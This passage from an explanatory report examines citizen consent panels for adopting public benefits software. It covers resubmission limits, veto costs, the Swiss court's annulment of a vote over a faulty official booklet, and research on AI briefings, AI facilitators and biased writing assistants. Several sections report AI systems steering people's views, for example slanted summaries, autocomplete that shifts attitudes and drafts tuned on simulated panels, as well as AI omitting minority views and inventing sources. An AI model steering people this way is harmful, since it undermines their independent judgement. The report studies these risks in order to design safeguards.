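If each new panel has a 30 percent chance of approving a proposal, the chance that three panels all refuse is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so at least one approves it 66 percent of the time. With five panels, that rises to 83 percent. Prosecutors who took a refused case to one grand jury after another relied on the same effect.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the proposal has a flaw that any panel would see, the second and third panels will probably refuse it too. But the supplier also learns from each refusal. It could study the questions members asked its assistant and have AI rewrite the briefing around them, which might improve its chances without any change to the software. Or it might fix the error pattern that worried the panel, which is what a refusal ought to achieve. A good rule lets the supplier return only after improving the software.

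US law offers several models for limiting how soon a measure can be resubmitted. *Neb. Rev. Stat. §§ 18-2519*, a Nebraska statute on city initiatives, bars petitioners from submitting the same measure, "either in form or in essential substance", more than once every two years. Nebraska requires a gap of three years for statewide initiatives. Massachusetts bars a measure that is substantially the same as one on the ballot at either of the last two state elections. Montana's legislature voted in 2023 to bar initiatives substantially the same as one defeated in the previous four years, according to Ballotpedia's *Analysis of 2018-2023 changes to laws governing ballot measures*. An official or a court usually has to decide whether two measures are the same, and that judgement will matter more now that AI can reword a rejected proposal in seconds.

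These limits all apply to citizens' petitions, but governments resubmit proposals too. In 2018, South Dakota's legislature asked voters to require 55 percent support for constitutional amendments, and 54.32 percent voted no, according to Ballotpedia's *South Dakota Constitutional Amendment X*. Voters rejected a 60 percent rule for tax-related measures in 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *South Dakota voters to decide on 60% supermajority requirement for constitutional amendments* (2025). In 2026 they rejected the broader 60 percent rule for constitutional amendments. The three measures differed enough that a ban on resubmitting the same measure might not have stopped any of them.

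For a certain period after a binding no vote, the Venice Commission bars governments from adopting the rejected text without another referendum. According to its explanatory notes, this period can last until the end of the legislature's term. The law may also exclude new referendum requests on the same issue during that time. A similar rule would stop the county from officially refusing the software and then buying it as a small "trial" that needs no approval.

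Waiting also gives the effects of persuasion time to fade, as they did in the experiments with expert humans. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* proposes a compulsory cooling-off period, with moderated public debate, between an initiative's qualifying for the ballot and the vote. Altman contrasts this with Qatar, where 90.6 percent of voters approved ending legislative elections in November 2024, a few weeks after the emir announced the referendum. A delay helps little if the sponsor's assistant is still answering members' questions on the day of the second vote.

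A designer could instead let the sponsor return early but make approval harder. The total chance of approval over three independent tries would stay at 30 percent if each try had an 11 percent chance. Requiring approval from two separate panels comes close to that, since a proposal with a 30 percent chance before each would pass both 9 percent of the time. Different authors would need to write the two panels' briefings, because otherwise the same slant could sway both panels.

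### Who controls the budget, staff and agenda

Someone has to hire the facilitators, invite the experts and choose the question. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) developed the Democracy Levels framework for AI companies and governments. The framework ranks arrangements by how much of this power the authority has given up.

| Level | What the public body can do | The county's version |
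|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The county buys the software without asking |
| 1 | Advise when asked, on a question the authority chose | The panel writes a report the county may ignore |
| 2 | Write a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under preset rules | The panel's conditions apply unless the council votes them down |
| 3 | Make a decision that the authority cannot veto | The software stays off if the panel refuses |
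| 4 | Make such decisions automatically whenever a set condition arises | Any software that can stop payments goes to a panel |
| 5 | Also decide when and how such bodies meet | Residents' bodies choose which software needs a panel and set its procedures |

A consent checkpoint needs at least level 3, because at level 2 the county could override a refusal. It needs level 4 if the sponsor would otherwise choose when to ask for consent. The county's panel has that much power, yet officials still accepted the supplier's briefing because they still controlled the procedures.

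AI companies have given away less decision-making power, and none of the examples here gives binding power to a representative body. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans for principles to guide a model, then used a slightly altered version to train a research model. Ovadya and colleagues put this at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts, which is level 4, but it was not designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative but only advise.

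Ovadya and colleagues favour having an outside organisation run the process, much as vendors supply election systems, partly because the separation can help prevent fraud. This arrangement works less well if the county picks the organisation each time and can drop one whose panels refuse too often. A law could set the panel's budget before any proposal arrives, fund it through a fee on suppliers, and have an independent office award multi-year contracts. The panel could also have its own money to hire an expert and the right to extend its sessions.

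Threlkeld would go further and have juries choose a commission of perhaps four people to design the procedures, with a separate commission to administer them. An annual "agenda jury" would decide which commissions to create or renew, and juries would set the commissions' budgets.

Advocates of sortition disagree about how far the people selected should govern themselves. The draft paper *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* proposes that juries of 500 to 1,000 people choose among legislators' bills. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic asked who would watch the supposedly neutral moderators. The paper's author replied that juries would appoint them and perhaps vote on removing them. Another critic objected that having experts write the rules in advance is itself a form of elite control. The author answered that a long-serving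 body free to write its own rules could raise its pay or interfere with the selection of new members. Both concerns are reasonable, and a county could address much of both by letting members call witnesses and add questions but not change their own pay or terms.

### What a strong veto costs

Every rule that makes a bad approval less likely also blocks some good proposals. If 100 members vote independently under a two-thirds rule, and each has a 60 percent chance of supporting a good proposal, the proposal fails 91 percent of the time. British Columbia's 60 percent rule blocked a voting system that most voters supported. In South Dakota, only four of the 13 ballot measures proposed since 2020 passed, and none of those passed in the past five years reached 60 percent, according to the reporter Emily DeCock. A 60 percent rule for constitutional amendments would have blocked the state's 2022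 expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

Each added veto also makes approval less likely. If a project needs approval from three independent bodies, each with an 80 percent chance of agreeing, it has only a 51 percent chance of getting all three approvals.

Delay also harms people. If the county's software really did pay simple claims at once, and a panel refused it because of a rival supplier's misleading attack, a two-year bar on resubmission would leave about 80,000 claims in the slow system. The families waiting for that money would probably never know that the panel had delayed it, whereas a family whose payment the software wrongly stopped would have someone to blame, so designers can easily give too little weight to the harms of refusal.

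A consent checkpoint may be too slow to work in an emergency. The draft on juries accepts that organisers may not be able to select, gather and brief jurors within days, and would leave most emergency powers with the legislature. Ovadya and colleagues answer the general complaint about slowness by arguing that better funding and design can make these processes faster. They also note that a binding decision can expire after two years, or sooner if a set condition is met.

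An expiry date could reduce the harm from both kinds of mistake. The county might accept a simple majority for a one-year approval, provided it kept enough staff to return to the old system and the software shut off automatically unless a new panel renewed the approval. If the county planned to dismiss those staff and sign a ten-year contract, a two-thirds rule would be easier to justify, because a later panel could do little to undo the decision.

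## Preparing the question and the briefing material

An expiry date limits how long a bad approval can last, but members still decide based on what they read. Errors, omissions, framing and order in the written material can all steer them. The county's panel has already encountered an error (the five-day wait) and an omission (the mistakes among people with irregular hours). Framing and order can influence members even when the facts are accurate and none are missing.

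A checker can find errors in the briefing material by comparing it with its sources. Omissions are harder to find because the checker has to know what is missing. Complaints about framing or order are usually matters of opinion unless someone measures the effect.

### How summaries steer readers

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of selective emphasis. The researchers showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Of the 12 results on each page, four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four did neither. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of the results, written by the AI model GPT-4o under instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw the results alone.

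The summaries added no information to the page, but they shifted attitudes by 0.25 standard deviations when they stressed benefits and 0.27 when they stressed harms. Those effects fall between those of the slanted social media discussion (0.168) and the overt conversation (0.36) in the basic income study, though the topics and questions differed. Participants typically finished the study in under five minutes, and nobody checked whether the effects lasted.

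The effect on policy views, which are closer to a vote, was less even: summaries of harms shifted them by 0.23 standard deviations, but summaries of benefits shifted them by only 0.04, which could be due to chance. A briefing that praises a proposal may therefore win fewer votes than its effect on attitudes suggests. Summaries of benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew little about the topic, and most of the county's panel would know little about benefits software.

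Putting the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle increased its effect on attitudes but not on policy views. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied order more closely, using Amazon products. Their 278 participants rated a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags after reading the product descriptions. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in random order, and rated the product again after each. The summary had much more influence when it came first. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two sources conflicted, participants' ratings moved further towards the reviews.

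Participants also underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews in about 27 to 28 percent. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and choosing a dog leash for a friend is very different from voting on a benefits system. But if panel members also underestimate their briefing's influence, an organiser who asks them afterwards whether it swayed them will miss some of its effect. It would be safer to let members hear witnesses and see the original test results before they read any summary.

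### How AI performs as an author

Both experiments used summaries that researchers had slanted on purpose. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) examined summaries produced without any request for a slant. In February and March 2026 they collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets, using the AI tools in the Chrome, Edge and Comet browsers. On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in its summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining 14.7 percent contained something a reader could not verify from the article. Most of the faults were loose wording or added background, and under 1 percent of all sentences contained a made-up claim.

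The summaries also tended to be less slanted than the articles. About 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones received a more neutral summary, while about 95 percent of neutral articles received neutral summaries. An AI briefing could therefore be fairer than much of what panel members would otherwise read. But the browsers toned down 41 percent of articles that favoured Republicans and only 23 percent of those hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect differences in how the articles expressed their views.

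These averages are less reassuring for a consent checkpoint. At the same rates, a briefing of 200 sentences would contain five that contradict their sources and about 29 that members could not verify from them. The accuracy score covers only the sentences in a summary, so a briefing that omitted the software's error pattern could still score 100 percent. The browsers also removed or reduced anger in 56 percent of the articles that expressed it. That may improve a news summary, but it could turn a claimant's account of weeks without money into a calm paragraph about delays.

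Anna Mowbray tested how well ChatGPT could write briefings for a citizens' assembly while studying for a master's degree at the University of Bath (*How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*). ChatGPT wrote helpful summaries of the legal and ethical arguments about assisted dying, but it supplied no case studies or personal testimony. It often cited papers and websites that did not exist. It also tended to agree with the stance of the prompt, and it produced a plausible conspiracy story about 15-minute cities (neighbourhoods with most services a short walk away) when Mowbray asked for one.

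Mowbray used an early model, and newer ones that can search the web should invent fewer sources. Their tendency to agree with the prompt may be harder to remove, because they are built to follow instructions. The county might get a different briefing if a claimants' group wrote the prompt instead of the benefits office. It should therefore publish the prompt and the source documents with the briefing.

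### The Swiss vote on the marriage penalty

The clearest example of an official briefing that invalidated a vote did not involve AI. Some married couples in Switzerland paid more federal income tax than unmarried couples with the same income. The Christian Democrats proposed a constitutional ban on this "marriage penalty", which went to a national vote on February 28, 2016. Their text also defined marriage as a union between a man and a woman. Burger and Schaub's *«Ohrfeige» für den Bundesrat* (2019), a history of the vote, gives that definition as the main reason other parties opposed the initiative.

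Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, sends voters an explanatory booklet before each national vote. A Swiss journalist quoted by Coda Story called it "like the Bible". In 2016, Swiss voters considered an initiative to end a tax penalty on married couples. The booklet stated that about 80,000 two-income married couples and "many" retired couples paid the penalty, and that ending it would cost between 1.2 and 2.3 billion francs a year. The initiative won in most cantons, the Swiss states, but it also needed a majority of voters, and it lost by 50.8 to 49.2 percent, or about 55,000 votes out of almost 3.3 million.

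In June 2018 the government announced that about 454,000 two-income couples paid the penalty. The tax administration had left couples with children out of its earlier count but included them in its cost estimate, so the initiative had looked like poor value. A voter who divided 1.2 billion francs by 80,000 couples, ignoring the pensioners, would have got 15,000 francs per couple. With the corrected number, the answer is about 2,600 francs.

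Several citizens challenged the result, and in April 2019 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court annulled it. No court had overturned a national vote since the modern Swiss state began in 1848, according to Lettau (2019), in *A clear judgement with unclear consequences*. *1C_338/2018* (2019), one of the court's two judgments, identifies three faults in what voters had read. The number was wrong by a factor of more than five, the government had presented an estimate as a fact, and the estimate rested on data from 2001 that officials knew were out of date.

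The government had written "about 80,000", but the judges thought readers would take "about" to mean ordinary rounding. The figure also looked like a reliable count next to the vague "many" for retired couples. The government could have warned readers that the estimate was unreliable or given no number at all. According to a newspaper report that Burger and Schaub cite, officials had reached a newer estimate of 140,000 before the vote but withheld it to avoid unsettling voters.

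Nobody could prove that the error had changed the result. A study based on a post-vote survey concluded that the initiative would probably have passed without its definition of marriage, and the government argued that this definition had mattered most. The judges set the survey aside because it could not show which argument had convinced each voter. They asked instead whether the error could have changed the outcome, considering its size, the narrow margin and how often officials and the media had repeated the figure. They weighed that possibility against the need for stable law. Annulling a no vote caused little disruption, since no new law had come into force.

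The government revoked the official result in June 2019, but the initiative never went to a second vote. The Christian Democrats disagreed among themselves about the definition of marriage, and the initiative's committee withdrew it in February 2020. Some voters demanded a repeat vote, but the court upheld the withdrawal that October, in *1C_105/2020 / 1C_129/2020* (2020).

On March 8, 2026, 54.3 percent of voters approved a different solution, taxing each person individually, according to SwissCommunity's *Vote of confidence for public broadcaster*. The change is expected to take effect on January 1, 2032, according to Mondaq, almost 16 years after the faulty booklet. The Centre Party, the Christian Democrats' successor, is still pursuing a separate initiative to return to joint taxation because it thinks the new system penalises households with one income. Parliament has rejected that initiative,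 by 24 votes to 21 in the upper house, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament rejects return to joint taxation of spouses*.

### What the ruling means for AI-written material

The Swiss judges looked at what voters knew and did not need to find that anyone had lied, so the same reasoning should apply if a government publishes an AI model's mistake. It also mattered that only the federal administration had the underlying data, so opponents could not expose the error during the campaign. The county's panel faces the same problem, because only the supplier has the full test results. An AI error about something anyone could look up would be a weaker reason to annul a vote.

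Swiss law also forbids the government to stay silent about facts important to the voters' decision, so omitting the error pattern could also count as a violation. Slanted but accurate information is harder to challenge. The court did annul a local vote in 2018 because the municipal executive had campaigned heavily and one-sidedly for two measures, which passed by 7 and 21 votes. But open campaigning leaves plenty of evidence, and margins that small are rare. If a briefing puts true facts in a favourable order, a judge has no false figure to cite and little basis for estimating the effect.

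A later case shows how hard it can be to reverse a yes vote. In 2022, 50.5 percent of Swiss voters approved a pension reform that raised women's retirement age. The booklet had put the pension system's financing needs over ten years at about 18.5 billion francs. Officials later found two faulty formulas in their software, and new models gave estimates of 10 to 20 billion. In *1C_487/2024* (2024), the judges criticised the government for not explaining how uncertain the figure was, but refused to annul the vote. They reasoned that voters should expect forecasts to be uncertain, and that this one was at most 1.85 times the new estimates. The reform had also taken effect, so shoppers were paying a higher sales tax and some disabled pensioners had started to receive benefits sooner.

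Legal certainty makes a mistaken approval harder to reverse than a mistaken rejection. This is a problem for consent checkpoints because the sponsor wants approval and often helps to write the briefing. The county could reduce this risk by waiting 60 days after an approval to switch on the software. If someone found a serious error during that time, the panel would vote again before any claimant depended on the new system.

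### Testing the question

In Britain, the Electoral Commission tests proposed referendum questions on members of the public. The Scottish government wanted to ask, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The commission found that "Do you agree" could lead people towards yes, and the 2014 ballot asked, "Should Scotland be an independent country?" Before the 2016 vote on the European Union, the commission recommended that a question about remaining a member also mention leaving.

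The county could show its clerk's question and an alternative wording to separate groups of residents and ask them to explain what each answer would do. If many people who read about "modernising benefit decisions" did not realise that software could stop a payment, the county should drop that wording. A few dozen interviews would probably be enough to find this kind of misunderstanding, and AI could cheaply suggest other wordings to test.

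Measuring how wording affects votes takes far more people. To reliably detect a five-point difference when opinion is evenly split, the county would need about 1,600 people for each version. Even then, the test would show only that the two wordings produce different answers, and someone would still have to choose one. Choosing the version that readers explain most accurately gives the county a reason that both sides can accept. Testing does not help if the sponsor has left the real decision off the ballot, as in Clarksville's vote on data center bonds.

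### Who writes the briefing

In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed, an advisory group with people from opposing sides reviews the briefing before participants see it. Each side has a strong motive to find the other's errors and omissions, and usually knows where to look. Coda Story reported that the Swiss government, after its mistake, had also introduced more checks on its booklet and was trying harder to give both sides equal weight.

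Under joint approval, an opponent can stall by refusing to sign, and the two sides may agree to leave out something that embarrasses both. For example, neither the supplier nor the officials' union may want the panel to know how often officials get claims wrong. Letting each side add a short reply, but not delete anything, avoids most of the stalling and makes omissions less likely. The opposing side also needs enough money to check the text, or it will sign without checking.

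In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, residents write the voters' guide page themselves, so neither the campaigns nor officials control the wording. But the residents can miss a fact if none of the witnesses raises it. If the county used this approach, a small group of residents would prepare the panel's briefing. That might be worth the cost for a ten-year contract, but probably not for a one-year trial.

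### A source for every claim

Every factual claim in a briefing should link to a document that members can open. For each figure, the briefing should also state the date of the data and whether the figure is a measurement, an estimate, a forecast or a promise. Under this rule, the Swiss government would have had to label its figure of 80,000 as an estimate from 2001 data. Readers might still have missed that the estimate excluded couples with children, unless an opponent had examined the method.

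AI can do much of the checking. Xia and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to decide whether each summary sentence was supported by its article, and its judgments matched those of human checkers on 94 percent of the sentences in a test sample. A county could run a similar check in minutes and have people review the doubtful sentences. This would catch claims that go beyond their source, but not errors in the source or facts the summary leaves out. For example, the 97 percent figure would pass because it matches the supplier's press release, even if the supplier's figure is wrong.

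### Witnesses chosen by members

Participants in a deliberative poll agree on questions in small groups and put them to experts with competing views. A panel could also choose some of the witnesses itself. This guards well against omissions, because a member who has claimed housing benefit may know whom to ask about suspended payments. It also brings in the personal testimony that Mowbray found missing from ChatGPT's briefings.

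Members cannot ask for a witness to a problem they have never heard of, so both sides should first nominate witnesses and explain what each could add. Testimony can also mislead members about how common an experience is. A family that lost its home after a wrongful suspension may affect them more than 38,800 correct decisions do, and a sponsor could equally bring a family that received its money within a day. Organisers can ask each witness, or someone else, to say how common the experience is.

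### Two independent briefings

A second briefing helps only if it is unlikely to share the first one's slant. Using a different AI model may not achieve this, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and two models that relied on the supplier's brochure would both repeat the 97 percent figure. The two writers therefore need separate access to the original test data and should not see each other's drafts. Having a person write one briefing without AI also removes the risk that two models share a habit, such as toning down anger.

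If every member reads both briefings, they can see where the two disagree and ask witnesses about it. The organiser should have half of them start with one briefing and half with the other, so that neither author always benefits from being read first. Two briefings cost more and take longer to read. Some members may also conclude from the disagreements that nobody knows the answer, which would help whichever side gains from doubt.

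### Drafts tested on simulated panels

A sponsor can also use AI to predict which briefing would win the most votes. It would ask a model to play the part of each panel member, show the simulated members many drafts, and submit the one with the most approval. Campaigns have long tested messages on focus groups, but real participants cost money and may tell others what they saw. Simulated participants cost very little, and the sponsor can match them to the panel's published ages, jobs and neighbourhoods.

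Some evidence suggests that this could work. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 predict the effects measured in 70 US survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, out of a possible 1. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

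Other results are less encouraging for a sponsor. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's simulated answers varied less than real people's and changed with small differences in the prompt. Ranking fifty similar briefings is also harder than predicting the results of fifty very different experiments. Newer models may do better at both, but none of these studies tested predictions for a group that had discussed the material and heard witnesses.

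Even weak predictions can help a sponsor that tests enough drafts. Suppose the drafts' true approval rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the predicted rates have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true ones. Choosing the draft with the highest predicted approval would then gain about 3.4 points on average with 50 drafts and about 4.9 with 1,000. If each of the county's 48 members had a 50 percent chance of approving an ordinary draft, the gain from 1,000 drafts would raise the chance of a majority from 44 to about 70 percent, even if every sentence in the chosen draft were true.

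A ban on simulated panels would be nearly impossible to enforce, since the sponsor can run them in private. The county could require the supplier to disclose every draft it tested and the approval predicted for each, with a penalty for hiding any. But keeping the supplier from controlling the final text would be more reliable. Careful tuning loses much of its value if an opponent can reply, another author writes the second briefing, and an editor changes the order. Organisers can use simulations too, for example to find sentences that people with different backgrounds might misread, as long as they confirm the results with real residents.

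### The benefits panel, prepared again

In the invented case, tests with residents might lead the county to replace the clerk's question about modernisation with the one about stopping payments before an official has read the claim. A second question would ask whether the county may use the software if an official reads the claim first. The AI's draft had turned this condition, set by 30 members, into a request, and the second question would let them vote for it directly.

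The supplier would have to give its full test results to two authors. One would work for the supplier and could use AI. The other would work for a claimants' organisation, funded by a fee on the supplier, and would write without AI. The revised text might read: "In the supplier's own tests, the software decided 97 percent of claims correctly. At that rate, it would decide about 1,200 of the county's 40,000 yearly claims wrongly. Most errors in the tests affected people whose working hours change from week to week." The text would label the five working days as a contract target, not a measurement.

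Both authors would also have to state how often officials make mistakes now, which the original briefing left out. Suppose officials get 4 percent of claims wrong, or 1,600 a year. The software would then make 400 fewer mistakes, but more of them might affect shift workers. The current error rate helps the supplier's case, so a briefing written only by its critics might have left it out. The residents on the panel, rather than either author, would have to decide whether fewer mistakes overall justify more for one group.

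On the first day, members would hear from claimants, benefits officials and an independent software tester, with at least two witnesses of their own choosing. They would read the two briefings only after that, with 24 members starting on each. The organiser could take a secret poll after the first briefing to see whether the two groups differed. With so few people, a gap of less than about 28 percentage points could easily be chance, so the poll would detect only a very strong effect.

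## Using AI to facilitate discussion and draft conclusions

After the witnesses and the two briefings, the county's 48 panel members have to discuss the software and write down what they decide. In the first version of the case, a moderating program moved on from a woman's account of her suspended claim, and an AI draft turned a condition set by 30 members into a request. AI can also moderate and draft well, and cheaply enough for a county to hold panels it could not otherwise afford. Whoever chooses the tool has to work out which tasks it can do without making part of the decision for the panel.

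### Eleven possible uses

A citizens' assembly could use AI in at least eleven ways.

| Stage | What AI could do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Group the public's suggestions to help set the agenda |
| Learning | Simplify and summarise the material; suggest questions for experts; answer members' questions |
| Discussion and decision | Facilitate; measure the quality of the discussion as it happens; play devil's advocate; combine the results from many tables; draft statements that most members could accept |
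| Follow-up | Explain the result to different audiences |
| Every stage | Translate |

Members can check some of these uses of AI more easily than others. They can ignore a question that AI suggests for an expert, or answer an objection it raises as devil's advocate. But they can't easily tell whether it translated another member's words correctly, or whether its summary of the other tables left something out. The danger is greatest when AI controls what members learn about one another's views, as it can when it runs the discussion or writes the statements they adopt.

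### Running the discussion

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland) argues that AI should do much of the work of facilitators, whose cost helps keep assemblies small. Under its proposal, AI would group and summarise thousands of comments, prompt people to reflect, and keep the discussion civil and evenly shared. Each extra participant would then require only some extra computing power, and the price of AI work of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

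Simple automation has been used to moderate online discussions for years. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), written by the developers of a Stanford University platform, reports that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. The platform puts people into online groups, ideally of 8 to 15, manages the speaking queue and agenda, and privately prompts quiet members to speak. A Finnish experiment randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three, and a later trial in Nepal mostly repeated the result. The discussions may still have differed in other ways, but a panel would probably lose little by letting software manage the queue.

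Other AI facilitators take part in the discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose among job candidates in an online chat. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so a group had to pool its knowledge to find the best candidate. The AI didn't know the right answer, but it summarized the discussion, nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate. Of the groups with the AI, 56.5 percent agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6 percent of those without it. The county's panel also needs to pool its knowledge if only one member has worked in a benefits office.

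AI helped less when there was no right answer. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because it made the discussion feel more inclusive, although the talking was shared about as unevenly as before. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI had shifted the outcome.

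Each discussion lasted only five minutes, and the researchers had not planned the analysis that found the shifts. The result is still a reason not to judge a facilitator by a satisfaction survey, because the panel might like a program that had moved its decision.

AI may also help members who disagree with more powerful colleagues. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two methods in groups of senior and junior members. When the AI posted counterarguments of its own, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. When it also reworded and posted juniors' private messages, juniors wrote more but felt less safe and less influential. Seniors often discounted what the AI wrote, and juniors felt the reworded points were no longer theirs. At the county's tables, the program would probably do better to give the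 woman with the suspended claim more time than to make her case for her.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 and named after the philosopher. It looks for a statement that people with different opinions can all endorse. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain the procedure:

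1. Each member of a group of up to five writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the statements.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots. It can use the Schulze method, under which a statement that would beat every other one in a head-to-head vote wins.
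5. Members see the leading statements, rank them, and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements. Members rank these too, and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

A group spends about 15 minutes on each question, and its members never talk to one another. People endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. The mediators needed several minutes to write a statement, while the machine needed seconds. The round of criticism raised approval further, and groups were less divided afterwards. The results held up in a sample chosen to resemble the UK population.

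The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The model that predicted rankings was small and already dated in 2024, but it did better than a much larger general model because the researchers had trained it on real people's rankings. An organiser who simply asks a commercial chatbot for a consensus statement should not expect the same results.

People can also endorse a statement without consenting to a proposal. Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people will accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't fully believe it. All 48 panel members might endorse "We want families to receive the right payment quickly", whether or not they want the software. Tessler and colleagues say the system should supply proposals for people to discuss and then approve or reject, not make binding policy by itself. The panel would still need to vote on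 a specific question.

### Where a slant can enter

An AI can report different but equally correct results depending on how it groups the members' views. Suppose 10 of the 48 members would approve the software outright, 30 would approve it only if an official reads each claim before payment stops, and 8 would refuse it altogether. If the AI sorts them by whether they could support the software, it will report 40 in favour and 8 against. If it sorts them by whether software may stop a payment before an official has read the claim, it will report 10 in favour and 38 against. The Stanford platform's developers have begun to use similar grouping on questions for experts, combining those from many small groups into "Superquestions" within minutes. This could easily replace a question about how long a wrongly suspended family waits with a general one about payment times.

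The choice of which statement to show first matters because members then spend their time criticising that one. Suppose three members of a table of five prefer a statement that includes the condition about officials, and two prefer one without it. The statement with the condition should win, but it loses if the model wrongly predicts the preference of one of those three and is right about everyone else. A model that predicted each member's preference correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would pick the wrong winner in about 22 percent of such cases. Showing members both statements would fix this mistake, but only if the AI had written the better one. The researchers had not built in any way to ensure that the 32 candidate statements covered the range of views.

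Tessler and colleagues warn that a prediction model could be less accurate for members who struggle to put their views into words or who don't write standard English. It might well mispredict the views of the woman with the suspended claim.

AI summaries tend to leave out minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries systematically under-represented minority positions. The Habermas Machine did better. It gave majority and minority opinions their proper weight at first and gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism, so designers can evidently influence which views a summary keeps.

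Minority views are harder to keep in a larger group. An AI mediator asked to find common ground among 1,000 people might write a bland statement or include opinions that nobody had expressed, and no human could easily check it. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing the 1,000 into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then combining the tables in clusters of ten. People could then inspect the statements at every level.

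But a view can gradually disappear this way. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people share an objection and sit at tables chosen at random, and each table's statement mentions a view only if at least three of its members hold it. About seven tables would mention the objection. If a cluster's statement mentioned it only if at least three of its ten tables did, there would be about a 75 percent chance that no cluster's statement mentioned it. The final text would then probably omit an objection held by one person in ten.

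A second AI may not catch the omission. When general-purpose models rated summaries for qualities such as neutrality and how well each summary represented an individual's opinion, their ratings correlated only weakly with people's ratings, never above 0.4 out of a possible 1. A model trained on human ratings still reached only about 0.48.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who exchange views through an AI that slightly alters their messages, and shows that the AI's bias can grow as they respond to one another. The county would run this risk if it used the same program to pass summaries between tables all weekend.

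### Writing with a biased assistant

If members write the conclusions themselves, AI may still suggest the words, since autocomplete is now common in email and word processors. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant set up to favour one side, and it affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards.

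In March 2026, a team including Mor Naaman of Cornell University reported two larger experiments in *Science Advances*. The preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports 2,582 participants in total. They wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. If someone began "In my view", the AI assistant might suggest an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional.

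Participants then gave their own answer on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those without it. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions moved toward its position. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

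The researchers also showed some people the suggestions as ordinary text. This had less effect, so part of the assistant's influence came from writing with it. Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. A notice on the county's laptops that the AI may be biased would therefore probably do little to protect the panel.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, suggest how this happens. They replayed writing sessions to 19 people and asked what they had been thinking, then analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The assistant's suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writers had worked out what they wanted to say. The writers judged the suggested point and built on it instead of searching their memories for one of their own. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the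 finished essays, even after allowing for text the writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control throughout because they could always edit the text.

Panel members could easily make the same mistake about an AI draft. They can change every sentence, but once they start reading, they may think mainly about whether its points are acceptable and stop thinking about what is missing. These experiments tested people writing alone with deliberately biased assistants. An ordinary assistant would probably be less biased, and one member of a group might notice what the others had missed.

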